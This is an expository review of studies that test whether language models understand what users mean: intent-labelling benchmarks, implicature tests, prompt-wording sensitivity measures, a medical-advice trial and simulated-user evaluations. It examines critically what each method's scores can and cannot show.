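*What Prompts Don't Say* found that a model update is more likely to worsen behaviour the prompt leaves unspecified than behaviour it specifies. A new model can therefore infer more of what users want on average and still disappoint people who relied on the old one.

An average score can hide requirements that a new model no longer meets. Suppose an old model meets 70 of a company's 100 unstated requirements and a new one meets 75. The new model may have gained 5 and lost none, or gained 20 and lost 15. The score rises five points either way, but in the second case the company also has 15 new faults to find, with no clue in its prompts about where to look.

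The same is true when the average falls. GPT‑5 passed 92 of the 205 iPhone scenarios and GPT‑5.1 passed 42. GPT‑5.1 therefore failed at least 50 of the scenarios that GPT‑5 passed, and could have failed all 92 if the two models passed entirely different scenarios. A tester can find the actual number by listing gains and losses separately over several runs.

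## Tests of whether a model responds to meaning or to wording

A model can fail one of the iPhone scenarios because it misunderstood the user or because it didn't know what the phone could do. To separate these causes, some researchers remove the task and ask the model only what a person meant. Others keep a simple task and vary the speaker or the wording to find out what the model's answers depend on.

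### Choosing a meaning from a list

*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combines 49 existing datasets that label the intent behind a text. Many contain everyday requests, such as booking a flight or asking a bank for help. Others contain maths lessons, hate speech, propaganda or citations in scientific papers. The test therefore measures how well a model recognises intent in general, and only some of its questions are about what a user wants from an assistant.

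The original labels were often one to three words long. One dataset, about why scientists cite each other's work, had the label "uses", which means little on its own. Yin and colleagues followed the datasets' own guidelines to rewrite about 2,000 labels as fuller statements, so "uses" became "To use data, methods, etc., from the cited paper." They turned every item into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options, and drew the wrong options at random from the other labels in the same dataset.

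The main set has 12,909 questions and the harder Gem Set has 470. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when a model picks a wrong option or misses a right one. To save money, Yin and colleagues tested the commercial models on three random samples of 470 questions from the main set rather than all of it.

| Model | Main set | Gem Set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3% | 16.6% |
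| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 50.7% | 11.7% |

To build the Gem Set, Yin and colleagues kept only questions that all eleven open models had got wrong in their first run, so those eleven were bound to do badly. Seventeen of the 20 models scored below the 15.2 per cent expected from random guessing, but only the scores of the nine commercial models are informative.

Even so, GPT‑5.4 scored below the roughly 15 per cent expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often preferred one particular option marked wrong. It may have misread the text in the same way as the open models, but the label may also be wrong, or another option may fit just as well. If the tenant tells a friend, "He still hasn't paid me back," she could be complaining, asking for sympathy or both, and a dataset might count only one of these as correct.

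Selecting only the questions that every open model failed also raises the proportion with bad labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have bad labels, and the open models all fail 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the other 950. The harder set would then contain 45 questions with bad labels and 95 with good ones, so almost a third of its labels would be bad, compared with a twentieth in the original set.

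Yin and colleagues compare the models with a human score of 81.1 per cent on the main set, which they estimated without testing anyone. They used figures from the papers that introduced the datasets, mostly how often the labellers agreed. Only 20 of the 49 datasets have such a figure. For one of these, a set of messages that call for empathy, they entered 100 per cent because an expert had labelled it. A single expert's labels can't show how often other people would choose the same ones. This dataset supplied 50 of the 470 Gem Set questions, and GPT‑5.4 scored 2.8 per cent on them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between labellers is an imperfect substitute for testing people.

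Their training experiment gives a further reason to think that the labels matter. They trained Qwen3‑4B, a small open model, on 262,759 examples from the same datasets, and its score on the main set rose from 38.1 to 70.5 per cent. That is well above the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's best model. Qwen3‑4B probably learned how each dataset's labellers used their labels, since one round of training is unlikely to have made such a small model better than Gemini at understanding people.

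To check whether the training had taught something more general, Yin and colleagues repeated it twelve times, leaving out a different subject area each time. The model improved in every omitted area, which they take as evidence of better comprehension. But on the main set it gained less than 3 points in seven of the twelve areas. On everyday requests, it scored over 85 per cent after the full training, but only about 55, up from 50, when the training left out those requests. Leaving them out also removed at least 21 of the 49 datasets, so the model had less training overall.

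The scores therefore measure how often models disagree with the labels, and some unknown part of that disagreement is misunderstanding. Someone would have to read the disputed questions to find out how much. The test also can't show whether comprehension has improved over time, because it includes only one generation of each commercial model family.

The test in *Find the Intention of Instruction* (Moon, Seo and colleagues, 2025) relies less on labellers' vocabulary. Models see a text and four instructions and must choose the instruction that would produce the text. Most of the models tested struggled. This tests whether a model can connect an instruction with its result, but the instruction is written out, so the model doesn't have to guess anything left unsaid.

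### What an indirect reply means

Tests of implicature are older, and many also limit the possible answers. In a format that Ruis and colleagues used in 2023, one person asks a question, another replies indirectly, and the model classifies the reply as meaning yes or no. The tenant's remark that the date is the only thing her landlord will take seriously would fit this format.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models 718 such exchanges in English, with matching versions in Chinese. Guessing would get half right. In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 85.8 per cent, while DeepSeek‑V4‑Flash got only 65.8. Llama 3.3 70B got 64.9 per cent. Llama 3 8B, an older model with roughly a ninth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did better, with 69.5.

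Cao and colleagues also compared examples written for testing with dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. On the test examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the right ending for every joke and understood 98 per cent of the remarks that break one of Grice's maxims to imply something. On the sitcom dialogue, it scored 78 per cent on the jokes and 87 per cent on the remarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 63 to 27 per cent on the jokes. A nearly perfect score on test examples can therefore exaggerate how well a model follows a real conversation, although scripted comedy isn't typical conversation. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so some models might do better in ordinary use.

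In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), GPT‑4 and GPT‑4o interpreted implied meanings much as people did, and smaller models matched people less closely. GPT‑4o, the newer of the two, was more consistent across three kinds of message, but GPT‑4 matched people's interpretations more closely for messages that expressed a feeling or an opinion, with an R² of 0.97 against GPT‑4o's 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match).

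### Knowing when not to trust an inference

In most of these tests, the model only has to choose an interpretation. Bila and colleagues tested whether models also act on what they understand. In their block-building game, Build What I Mean, the model builds structures from the instructions of two speakers. Pragmatic Pia leaves out only what the builder can safely copy from the last structure, while Literal Lisa is careless about what she omits. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. After every turn, the builder sees the structure the speaker had in mind, so it can learn which speaker to trust.

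In one version, the game didn't allow questions, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT‑5.1's average confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. With complete instructions, the models were equally confident with both speakers. GPT‑5.1 and Gemini had apparently learned that Lisa's statements were reliable but that her omissions were not a reliable guide to what she meant.

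In the other version, the models could ask one question per turn, losing 5 points for each. A builder that had worked out the difference between Lisa and Pia would question only Lisa. The table shows the average number of questions and the share of correct structures. The scores in the last column follow from the rules of the game, and the last two rows describe hypothetical builders that never make a mistake in the building itself.

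| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | about 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | about 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | about 225 |
| Always copies the last structure | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Knows both speakers from the start | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT‑5.1 adjusted its confidence the most but never asked Lisa anything. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction. It still got almost six of the 40 structures wrong, so it must have made some mistakes after hearing the answer, perhaps because it asked about the wrong detail. All three models would have scored higher by copying the last structure every time and never asking.

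The models' ranking reverses depending on the measure used. GPT‑5.1 looks the most perceptive by its confidence ratings but the least reliable by the structures it built, while the opposite is true of Opus 4.5. A model's doubts are of little use to a tenant whose email has lost its deadline if the model didn't report them.

People who had played an earlier version of the game could also type questions, though nobody answered them. Half asked at least one. That half asked on 37 per cent of Lisa's turns and 28 per cent of Pia's, so they treated the speakers slightly differently. At the end, the models described Pia's instructions as easier to follow, but attributed this to Lisa leaving things out more often. Both speakers left out the same number of details. The models had detected a difference but described it wrongly, which is a reason to be careful with a model's own account of what it understood.

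The game tests only one inference, that a new structure resembles the last one. It also includes just one model from each of three companies, so it doesn't show whether later models from those companies do better.

### The same question in other words

A tester can also check comprehension without deciding what the right answer is, by asking the same question in several ways and seeing whether the answer changes. In a 2023 study that Kunievsky and Evans describe, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters, and a model's accuracy moved by as much as 76 percentage points.

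Much of this apparent sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point out that a rigid scoring program can reject a correct answer because the model phrased it in an unexpected way. They gave seven models questions from six tests, using twelve versions of the instructions for each test. On a science test called ARC‑Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the usual automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model graded Gemma 2's answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different versions of the instructions also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

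A stable average can hide changes in individual answers, which matter to a user who asks a question in only one way. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each test. For 27 per cent of the questions, the model was right under some of the twelve versions and wrong under others. On a difficult science test called GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48 per cent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that even the most stable models changed some answers when questions were reworded, and that stability often came with low accuracy.

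Model judges can also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that superficial changes to a judge's instructions altered its individual verdicts, although its overall agreement with people stayed about the same. A judge's verdicts probably vary less when it compares an answer with a known solution, as in Hua and colleagues' study, than when it rates quality.

### Two conditions for comprehension

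Stability isn't enough on its own, because a model that answered "42" to everything would be perfectly stable. Kunievsky and Evans therefore define intent comprehension by two conditions. When two prompts express the same intent, the model should give the same answers with the same probabilities. When two prompts express different intents, the probabilities should differ. If π(· | *p*) stands for the probabilities of all the model's possible answers to prompt *p*, the conditions are:

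- Consistency: if *p* and *q* have the same intent, π(· | *p*) = π(· | *q*).
- Sensitivity: if *p* and *q* have different intents, π(· | *p*) ≠ π(· | *q*).

For example, a traveller might ask for the fastest way to Terminal B, or say that her flight is boarding and ask for a shortcut there. Kunievsky and Evans treat both requests as expressing the same intent, whereas asking how crowded Terminal B is expresses a different one.

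The first condition is too strict if taken literally, because a model would fail it by writing "three" slightly more often after one wording and "3" slightly more often after another. Kunievsky and Evans therefore let an evaluator give each answer a value, so that "three" and "3" count as equal, and they allow small differences in the probabilities.

Kunievsky and Evans's definition of intent is also narrower than what a user wants. It refers to the range of answers a prompt calls for. If both prompts asked for a 1 or a 0, "Will a fair coin land heads?" and "Is a random number between −1 and 1 positive?" would have the same intent, because both call for an even split. Few people would say that the two questions share an intent. The definition makes more sense for similar questions that differ in one important detail, which is what Kunievsky and Evans used.

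### Splitting up the variation

To measure the two conditions, a tester asks several questions, words each one in several ways and collects repeated answers to every prompt. She then divides the total variance of the answers into three shares:

- Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share due to differences between the average answers to different questions.
- Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share due to differences between the average answers to different wordings of the same question.
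- Model uncertainty (MU) is the share that remains when the model answers the identical prompt again and again.

Suppose the tenant asks how many hours it takes to clean a small flat and a large one, and model A's answers average 10 and 20 hours. Both averages are 5 hours from the overall mean of 15, so the difference between the flats contributes a variance of 5² = 25. One wording of each question raises the average by about 2.2 hours and another lowers it by the same amount, which contributes about 5. Repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 20. These variances add up to 50, so the shares are 0.50 for IS, 0.10 for AS and 0.40 for MU.

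Kunievsky and Evans combine these shares into two scores. The meaningful variability share (MVS) leaves out the random variation and gives the proportion of the rest that comes from intent:

MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

The intent comprehension index (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS)

Now suppose model B hardly distinguishes the two flats. Its answers average about 12 hours for one and about 18 for the other, changing the wording moves them by an hour either way, and most of the variation is random.

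| | IS | AS | MU | MVS | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Model B looks purer by MVS because it reacts so little to the prompt that the wording has almost no effect, and because MVS excludes the random variation that makes up 78 per cent of the total. The tenant would learn little from asking B, since it would often give a higher estimate for the small flat than for the large one. ICI reflects this because it includes IS, and by that measure A is well ahead.

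But ICI also depends on how random the answers are, which a tester can partly control with a setting called temperature. If the randomness could be removed from both models without changing anything else, A's ICI would rise to 0.83 and B's to 0.91, putting B ahead. Two models tested at different temperatures could therefore have different ICIs even if they respond to questions and wordings in the same way.

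### What five open models did

Kunievsky and Evans had GPT‑4.1 write questions that call for an estimate, such as how many days a food keeps in a typical American grocery store. Each question had a blank for the detail that changed the intent. In the grocery question, the blank could be milk, eggs, lettuce or one of nine other foods. The questions covered transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning.

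GPT‑4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two other languages, at least one of them Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and back into English. It then checked that the meaning had not changed. For each question, Kunievsky and Evans kept the ten of 500 candidate rewordings that differed most from one another. Two people compared a sample of 200 reworded questions with the originals. One judged that 95 per cent kept the same intent, and the other judged that 91 per cent did.

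The main text of Kunievsky and Evans's paper mentions 24 questions across the five subjects, but an appendix gives 24 for each subject, or 120 in all. The number of answers shows that the appendix is right. With 12 details, 10 wordings and 25 answers to every prompt, 120 questions would produce 1.8 million answers from five models, while 24 questions would produce only 360,000. Kunievsky and Evans collected 1,772,492 valid answers.

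The five models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and Gemma 3 12B and 27B from Google. Intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the two small Llama models and about 50 per cent in the three larger models. ICI was also higher for the larger models, but it levelled off, with the 12B Gemma scoring almost as high as the 70B Llama.

The small models had the higher MVS, as in the invented example, partly because they barely reacted to anything. But the larger models also reacted more strongly to the wording. If the larger models had differed only in being less random, IS and AS would have grown in the same proportion and MVS would have stayed the same. Instead, MVS fell, so sensitivity to wording grew faster than sensitivity to intent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 or 0.2 reduced the random variation, especially in the small models, but this pattern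 remained.

Three individual questions illustrate how differently models can behave:

| Model and question | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B: bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at different times | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B: average daily waiting time, in different situations | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 27B: a city department's monthly hours on social planning tasks | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

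Llama 3B gave much the same spread of numbers for weekday mornings as for weekends. Gemma 27B's answers depended mainly on the phrasing. When asked how many hours a month the department spends coordinating events, it tended to answer about 40 for some wordings, 60 to 80 for others, and often more than 100 for still others. A user who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that a different phrasing could have doubled it.

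For all five models, wording made more difference on social planning questions than on questions about health, transport or personal finance. Llama 70B had the best (highest) IS for health and transport, and Gemma 27B had the best for the other three subjects.

Other testers could run the method with far fewer answers. When Kunievsky and Evans recalculated the shares from five answers per prompt instead of 25, the average IS was 0.387 rather than 0.385, and the other shares hardly changed.

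They also tried the method on decisions instead of estimates. The same five models read twelve loan applicants' profiles and either approved or rejected each loan or rated its risk from 1 to 5. Because there is no natural variance between "approve" and "reject", Kunievsky and Evans measured how unpredictable the decisions were (their entropy) and split that up in the same way. Llama 70B's decisions depended strongly on the applicants' profiles but also shifted noticeably with the wording. A bank that rephrased its prompt might therefore reject someone it would have accepted under the old wording.

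### What a high score leaves open

The study includes no frontier models, and the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models may respond to wording quite differently. It also can't show whether newer models understand people better than older ones, because its three Llama models differ greatly in size as well as in release, and either could explain the differences in their results.

The questions are also much more complete than most real requests. They specify the quantity, the place and the unit, and the system prompt told the models always to give a number. No question requires a model to work out something the user hasn't mentioned, such as the tenant's deadline.

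A low IS isn't always a fault. One set of questions asks for the average body mass index of different groups of Americans, including adults and middle-aged adults. The true averages for those two groups are probably close, so an accurate model would give similar answers and appear insensitive to the change. This matters less when models are compared on the same questions, though the more accurate model could still score lower.

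The most important limitation is that a model can misunderstand a request consistently and still score well. Suppose it reads every question about costs per year as one about costs per month. Its answers would all be a twelfth of the correct value, but they would still change with the intent and stay the same across wordings. Dividing every answer by twelve doesn't alter the shares of variance, so the model's ICI would be identical to that of a model that read the questions correctly.

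Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they want to complement tests of accuracy, not replace them. They also suggest combining the two by scoring each answer as right or wrong and then splitting up the variation in those scores. Suppose a tester asks for a shorter version of the tenant's email in ten different wordings, ten times each, and 15 of the 100 replies leave out the deadline. If the failures are spread evenly over the wordings, the tenant can do little except try again. If all 15 follow the same two wordings, a tenant who uses one of them will probably get a reply without the deadline, even though the model usually includes it.

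## Studies with people and with simulated users

In most of the tests so far, a researcher writes the prompt and decides what counts as a good answer. In a study with people, participants write their own prompts, read the answers and choose what to say next. If a model sends the tenant an email without the deadline, she may complain, write a better prompt or not reply, and her choice affects what she ends up with.

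To compare two models in a study with people, researchers assign participants to the models at random. If participants could choose, the most enthusiastic users might pick the newer model and write better prompts, which would make that model look better than it is. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the models. Researchers can also hide which model each person is using.

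### People who change their prompts

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's image generators DALL‑E 2 and DALL‑E 3 in an experiment with 1,893 people. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts to reproduce it, and the most successful fifth received a bonus. The models are old and produce pictures rather than text, but the design separates the gain due to a better model from the gain due to people changing their prompts.

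The target image also removes any doubt about what the user wants. A program measured how similar each generated picture was to the target. The same prompt can produce different pictures, so the researchers generated ten for each prompt and averaged the similarity scores.

People with DALL‑E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL‑E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen DALL‑E 3 prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen DALL‑E 2 prompt about 55 per cent of the time. People with DALL‑E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer, although nobody had told them which model they had.

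The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table gives the average scores relative to DALL‑E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Who wrote the prompts | Score on DALL‑E 2 | Score on DALL‑E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People using DALL‑E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| People using DALL‑E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Switching from DALL‑E 2 to DALL‑E 3 without changing the prompts produced 51 per cent of the gain. The rest came from people adapting their prompts to DALL‑E 3. On DALL‑E 2, the adapted prompts brought a small improvement that could easily be chance, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it. Comparisons of models on saved prompts can therefore depend on which model people wrote the prompts for.

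A third group also used DALL‑E 3, but GPT‑4 rewrote their prompts before the image model received them, which the participants couldn't see. The rewriting removed 58 per cent of DALL‑E 3's advantage. GPT‑4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which might please someone who wants an attractive picture but not someone who wants an exact copy.

Jahani and colleagues leave open whether the same split would hold for text models. People might even adapt to those in the opposite direction. If the tenant learns that a new model keeps her deadlines without being told, she may write shorter prompts. Her emails would be no better, but she would spend less time on them. A study that graded only the emails would not detect this improvement.

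### Medical advice from models and from conversations

The largest gap between what models can do alone and what people get from them appears in a medical trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of patients and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Three doctors had written the ten descriptions and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

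The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT‑4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343), Cohere's Command R+ (314) or a control group (301) whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT‑4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
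| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, people using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

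Sometimes the model never mentioned the correct diagnosis, although it could usually find it when given the whole scenario. At other times, the model mentioned it but the participant left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Bean told KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model", whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient wouldn't think to mention. The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and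 the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In two other conversations, the model's first suggestions were correct, but it added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT‑4o in very similar words and got opposite advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints one message, which describes a sudden headache, the worst ever, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT‑4o told that user to go to the emergency room. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the other user called the headache "terrible", and the model recommended lying down in a dark room. Bean attributes the different advice to the small difference in wording. That is plausible, but each message got only one reply, so random variation could also explain the difference. Sending both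 messages many times would show whether the wording was responsible.

The trial measures more than how well a model understands intent. Every participant clearly wanted to know what was wrong and what to do. A model that didn't ask about a stiff neck failed to get the information it needed, much like a model that doesn't ask the tenant which sentences to keep. But if the model named the right condition and the participant forgot it, the model had understood the request, and the problem was how it presented the answer.

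The participants were also role-playing. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may talk differently when the health problem is their own. Someone with a real headache can check whether her neck is stiff, while a participant has to remember whether the description mentioned it. Jahani and colleagues largely avoided this problem by keeping the target image on the screen.

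### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, but the paper didn't appear until February 2026. By then OpenAI had phased out the model they tested, and the company told CNA that its current models were significantly better at health questions. OpenAI based this on internal data about how often models make common kinds of mistake, which doesn't show whether people describe their symptoms more fully to a newer model or remember more of its advice.

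A GP who co-wrote the trial replies in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Those studies have problems too. One found that ChatGPT Health treated 51.6 per cent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the study forced the model to choose from four options and prevented it from asking questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT‑5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, both in that format and with messages written as a patient might write them, and concluded that the format caused the failures. But no patients took part, so this doesn't answer Bean's question either.

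In a more recent trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults used either an assistant designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment or a plain chatbot. Google ran the study and built both on the same language model. Clinicians who didn't know which was which preferred the assistant, and so did the participants. Better instructions to a model can therefore help people even if the model doesn't change. The clinicians' and participants' ratings weren't significantly correlated, so which conversations were rated best could depend on which group was asked.

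None of these trials compares a current text model with its predecessor among similar users. According to Newsmax, the Oxford team plans to repeat its study over time and in other countries, which could provide that comparison.

### Why developers simulate users

Studies with people are slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total for 2,400 responses. At that rate, 200,000 responses would cost over £240,000 in payments alone. With simulated users, researchers have produced more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000. They can also repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

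To build a simulated user, a developer gives a language model a goal, some facts and instructions on how to behave. The simulated tenant might be told that she wants a shorter email, that the landlord must pay by 14 March, and that she should mention the date only if asked. A program then passes messages between her and the model under test until the task is finished. Because the developer has written down what the tenant wants, a tester can grade the final email against the deadline. LHAW and *π-BENCH* both used simulated users for this reason.

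Whoever writes the script has to decide how much the simulated user says and when. If the simulated tenant mentions the deadline in her first message, the test no longer measures whether the model would have inferred it or asked about it.

### Instructions revealed in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions from existing tests of coding, mathematics and other tasks, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time.

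In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts in later messages. If the user has given the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60 but hasn't mentioned the melting, the model may answer three hours. When the user adds the melting, which removes eight snowballs an hour, the model should correct its answer to five hours.

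GPT‑4o mini played the user. It chose whichever piece of information fitted best into the conversation and rephrased it without changing its content. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulator or the grading software in fewer than 5 per cent, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2 per cent.

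All 15 models did worse when the information came in pieces over several messages, scoring on average 39 per cent lower than with the complete instructions. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1 per cent of their score with the complete instructions, so rewording wasn't the main cause of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT‑4o and GPT‑4o mini, splitting the instructions across just two messages caused a large loss.

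The models' consistency fell much more than their best scores. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16 per cent on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same user could therefore get an excellent answer or a useless one by chance.

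The models tended to answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions that they then kept. In one experiment, the simulated user repeated all the information in a final message. This raised GPT‑4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well short of the 93.0 it scored when given complete instructions at the start. The remaining gap probably came from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. The tenant may therefore do better to start a new chat with one complete request than to keep correcting the old one.

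Averaged over the six tasks, GPT‑4.1 beat GPT‑4o by 3.2 points on complete instructions and by 4.4 points when the information came in pieces. A user who explains things gradually would therefore be better off with GPT‑4.1, even though it lost nearly as large a share of its score as GPT‑4o did.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations don't represent real ones. They think the true losses are probably larger, since real users change their minds and may never supply all the information. But they concede that revealing one fact per message can seem unrealistic and adversarial. The tenant, for example, would normally paste the whole email into her first message. So the loss in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 39 per cent.

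### Reruns on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT‑5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, and that some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the two figures appear to use different baselines. According to The Decoder, the new test compared separate messages with the list of pieces, whereas the original 39 per cent was relative to the complete instruction. Measured against the list, the original loss would have been about 36 per cent.

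*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, and Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides the code for repeating the experiment. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested five models in a similar way. Luna lost the least, 13.7 points, and a Qwen model lost the most, 22.4. GPT‑4o lost 19.3. The models that did best on complete instructions didn't always lose the least, so a single-message test can't predict the loss.

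Some of the drop in performance in such tests may be unrelated to understanding. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that search documents before answering, and found that splitting a question into pieces changed which documents the search returned. A model is unlikely to answer well from the wrong documents. But models also did worse on split questions when no search was involved, so the changed search results explain only part of the drop.

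*ToolTurns* (2026) also shows why scores matter as well as losses. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7 per cent on opening requests to 68.6 on second follow-ups, a loss of 6.1 points. GPT‑5.4‑mini lost only 2.1 points, but it started at 57.6 and remained far behind. Some of the decline may come from the grading, because the judge didn't see the evidence a model had gathered earlier in the conversation.

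Researchers can test models on real people's messages instead of simulated ones without running a new trial. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions that real patients asked. GPT‑5 scored 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups, while GPT‑4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT‑5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. A test of opening questions alone would therefore have overstated the newer model's advantage in a longer conversation. The patients' questions are fixed, however, so they don't change in response to the model's answers.

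### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user can react, but often not as a person would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks. GPT‑5.2 always played the agent. The tasks came from τ‑bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test that OpenAI cited for GPT‑5.5. The table compares the human customers with those simulated by GPT‑4o.

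| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while a person might write only that she needs help with a return. They rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. GPT‑5.5 scored 98.0 per cent on the later test with GPT‑4.1 as the customer, so it may do worse with people.

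Testing with such customers could hide progress as well as exaggerate success. If a new model is better than the old one mainly at handling vague messages, the two will look alike in tests where the customer never sends any.

More capable models don't necessarily simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of realism into a score from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek‑V3.1, scored 76.0, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than the newer GPT‑5.1. Telling GPT‑5‑mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

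The choice of simulator can change a result as much as the choice of the model being tested. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT‑4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator along with the agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

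Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had failed every simulated run, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time. Part of the second difference may be luck, since each task had only five simulated runs. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success would fail all five about one time in six.

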